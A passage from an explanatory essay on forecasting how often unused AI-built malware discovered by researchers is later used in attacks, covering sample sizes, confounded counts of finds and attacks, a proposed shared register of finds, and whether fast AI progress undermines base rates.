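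An analyst who can't choose between these starting rates should report the range, such as 20% to 60%, because a single figure like 38% would be more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. A range that wide is not much help to a company deciding whether to act.

### How many finds it would take

To get a better starting rate, researchers need to follow a group of finds from the day of discovery. Suppose they want to know whether attackers use 10% of such tools within a year or 30%. By the usual formula, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 24 finds to have an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate if it is the true one (80% power).

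With 24 finds, the researchers could reject the 10% rate if attackers used six or more of the tools. This would happen only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 77% of the time if it were 30%. The 77% is slightly lower than the formula gives because the formula is an approximation.

Smaller differences take far more data to detect. Telling a 3% rate from a 6% rate would require more than 300 finds, and both rates are plausible readings of Unit 42's study.

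The finds must also be independent. For example, several tools by the same author may all go unused because the police arrested that author. Researchers also have to follow each tool for the full year, or correct for the ones they stopped watching early.

Public reports from August 2025 to the autumn of 2026 describe at least six AI-built or AI-driven tools that looked unused when researchers found them. Four of the six are hard to score:

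- **PromptLock** came from a university.
- **VoidLink** may already have had victims.
- **PROMPTFLUX** lost its accounts when Google disabled them.
- **The May 2026 exploit** went to the software's maker before the planned attack.

The other two are MalTerminal, which may itself be a proof of concept, and CLOSEDQUORUM, which researchers have followed for only a few months. At about five finds a year, collecting 24 would take nearly five years, even if all were usable.

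### Using the count of finds to predict attacks

Forecasters could also check whether a rise in finds comes before a rise in attacks, without tracking what happens to each tool. They would need monthly counts of finds and attacks, and would have to correct both.

Here are two invented quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of unused AI-built tools | 15 | 45 |
| Distinct tools | 10 | 20 |
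| Files searched | 50 million | 100 million |
| Distinct tools per 10 million files | 2 | 2 |

The number of reports tripled, partly because several companies wrote about the same tools. The number of distinct tools doubled, but researchers also searched twice as many files, so the number of tools found per file searched stayed the same. These counts therefore give no sign that people were building more tools.

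Dividing by the number of files only works if the searches are comparable. Researchers tend to look in the most promising places first, so a larger search may find fewer tools per million files even when authors are building more of them. A more sensitive filter may find more even when authors are not. Researchers could check for both problems by counting the ordinary unused malware found in the same searches. If AI-built and ordinary malware counts rise together, the search method has probably changed.

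Counts of attacks are no more reliable than counts of found tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. This can also make the two counts seem related when they are not. If a frightening news story makes companies look harder for AI-built malware, they will find more unused tools and also recognise more attacks as AI-enabled.

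Two series that both rise over time will appear related even if neither helps predict the other. AI models have been improving, so almost anything people do with them has probably been increasing. A fairer test is whether the number of tools found last quarter improves a forecast that already uses the number of attacks last quarter. The forecaster should choose the lag between finds and attacks in advance, because someone who tries every lag from one to twelve months will probably find one that seems to work.

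Such a test needs several rises and falls in attacks. The increase that the NCSC reported in November 2026 is only one, and a single increase can follow almost any signal by coincidence.

### A register of finds

Researchers could start collecting the missing data in a shared register of found tools. They would add each tool before anyone knew what would happen to it, which would prevent famous cases from dominating the record.

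| What to record | Details | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Version, fingerprints, related tools | Counting one tool several times |
| The discovery | Date, place, method and size of the search | Mistaking more searching for more tools |
| Evidence at the time | Development, servers, advertisements, signs of research | Guessing likelihood ratios |
| The search for victims | Who looked, where, for which version and until when | Treating silence as proof of disuse |
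| Interventions | Patches, closed accounts and arrests, with dates | Scoring prevented attacks as false alarms |
| Forecasts | Probabilities with and without an intervention, and deadlines | Judging with hindsight |
| The outcome | Known use, no known use, or a confirmed research tool, checked after 6, 12 and 24 months | Following some tools longer than others |

The people who judge the outcomes should not see the forecasts, and at least two of them should judge some of the same cases. In the 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes, two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both examined. If judges agreed much less often about found tools, the definition of "use" would need rewriting.

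Research tools should stay in the register, labelled as research. An analyst examining a new, anonymous program doesn't know whether it came from a university, so they need a base rate for all such programs, including research tools. An analyst who knows that the author is a criminal can use the rate for criminals' tools alone.

Security companies may be reluctant to share unpublished finds because a competitor might announce them first or an early report could alert the tool's owner. The register could keep entries private until an agreed date. FIRST, the association behind the EPSS exploit forecasts, might be a suitable host. The host would also need to ask companies for dull finds they had no plans to publish, which are probably the most useful entries because the public record has so few of them.

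### Whether AI is changing too fast for base rates

A serious objection to all of this is that a base rate describes what happened to earlier tools, and AI has changed both who can build a tool and what it can do. As of February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack in the real world. By November, Google had found attackers who automated everything from finding a flaw to breaking in. Collecting 24 finds and following each for a year could take so long that the resulting rate would already be out of date.

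*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that AI-enabled cyber threats differ too much from earlier ones to have good precedents, so the first risk models must rely heavily on experts' judgement. It notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants.

The objection is right that a number like 3% shouldn't be carried forward unchanged. But expert judgement also depends on past cases, and the experts in SaferAI's study disagreed widely about the quantities that a record of found tools could help estimate.

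AI also doesn't change every step between building a tool and using it. In an invented example, researchers find 100 tools. Criminals finish 25 of them but use only 10, because they never get access to a suitable victim for the other 15. Better AI then lets criminals finish 35 tools, but they still get access for only 40% of them, so they use 14. AI also makes building so easy that researchers find another 100 tools made by hobbyists and students, which nobody uses. The number of attacks rises by 40%, but the share of found tools that attackers use falls from 10% to 7%.

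Faster progress in AI can therefore make an old base rate too high or too low. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating each step separately and updating the ones that AI affects most. In this example, they would revise the share of tools that criminals finish and the number of harmless tools, but could keep the older figure for access until there was evidence that it had changed. They can also give recent finds more weight, though this reduces the effective sample size.

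Forecasters can test the objection by recording two probabilities for each new find, one based on past rates and one from experts who are free to ignore those rates. If the experts get clearly better Brier scores over the next few dozen finds, the past rates have probably stopped being useful.
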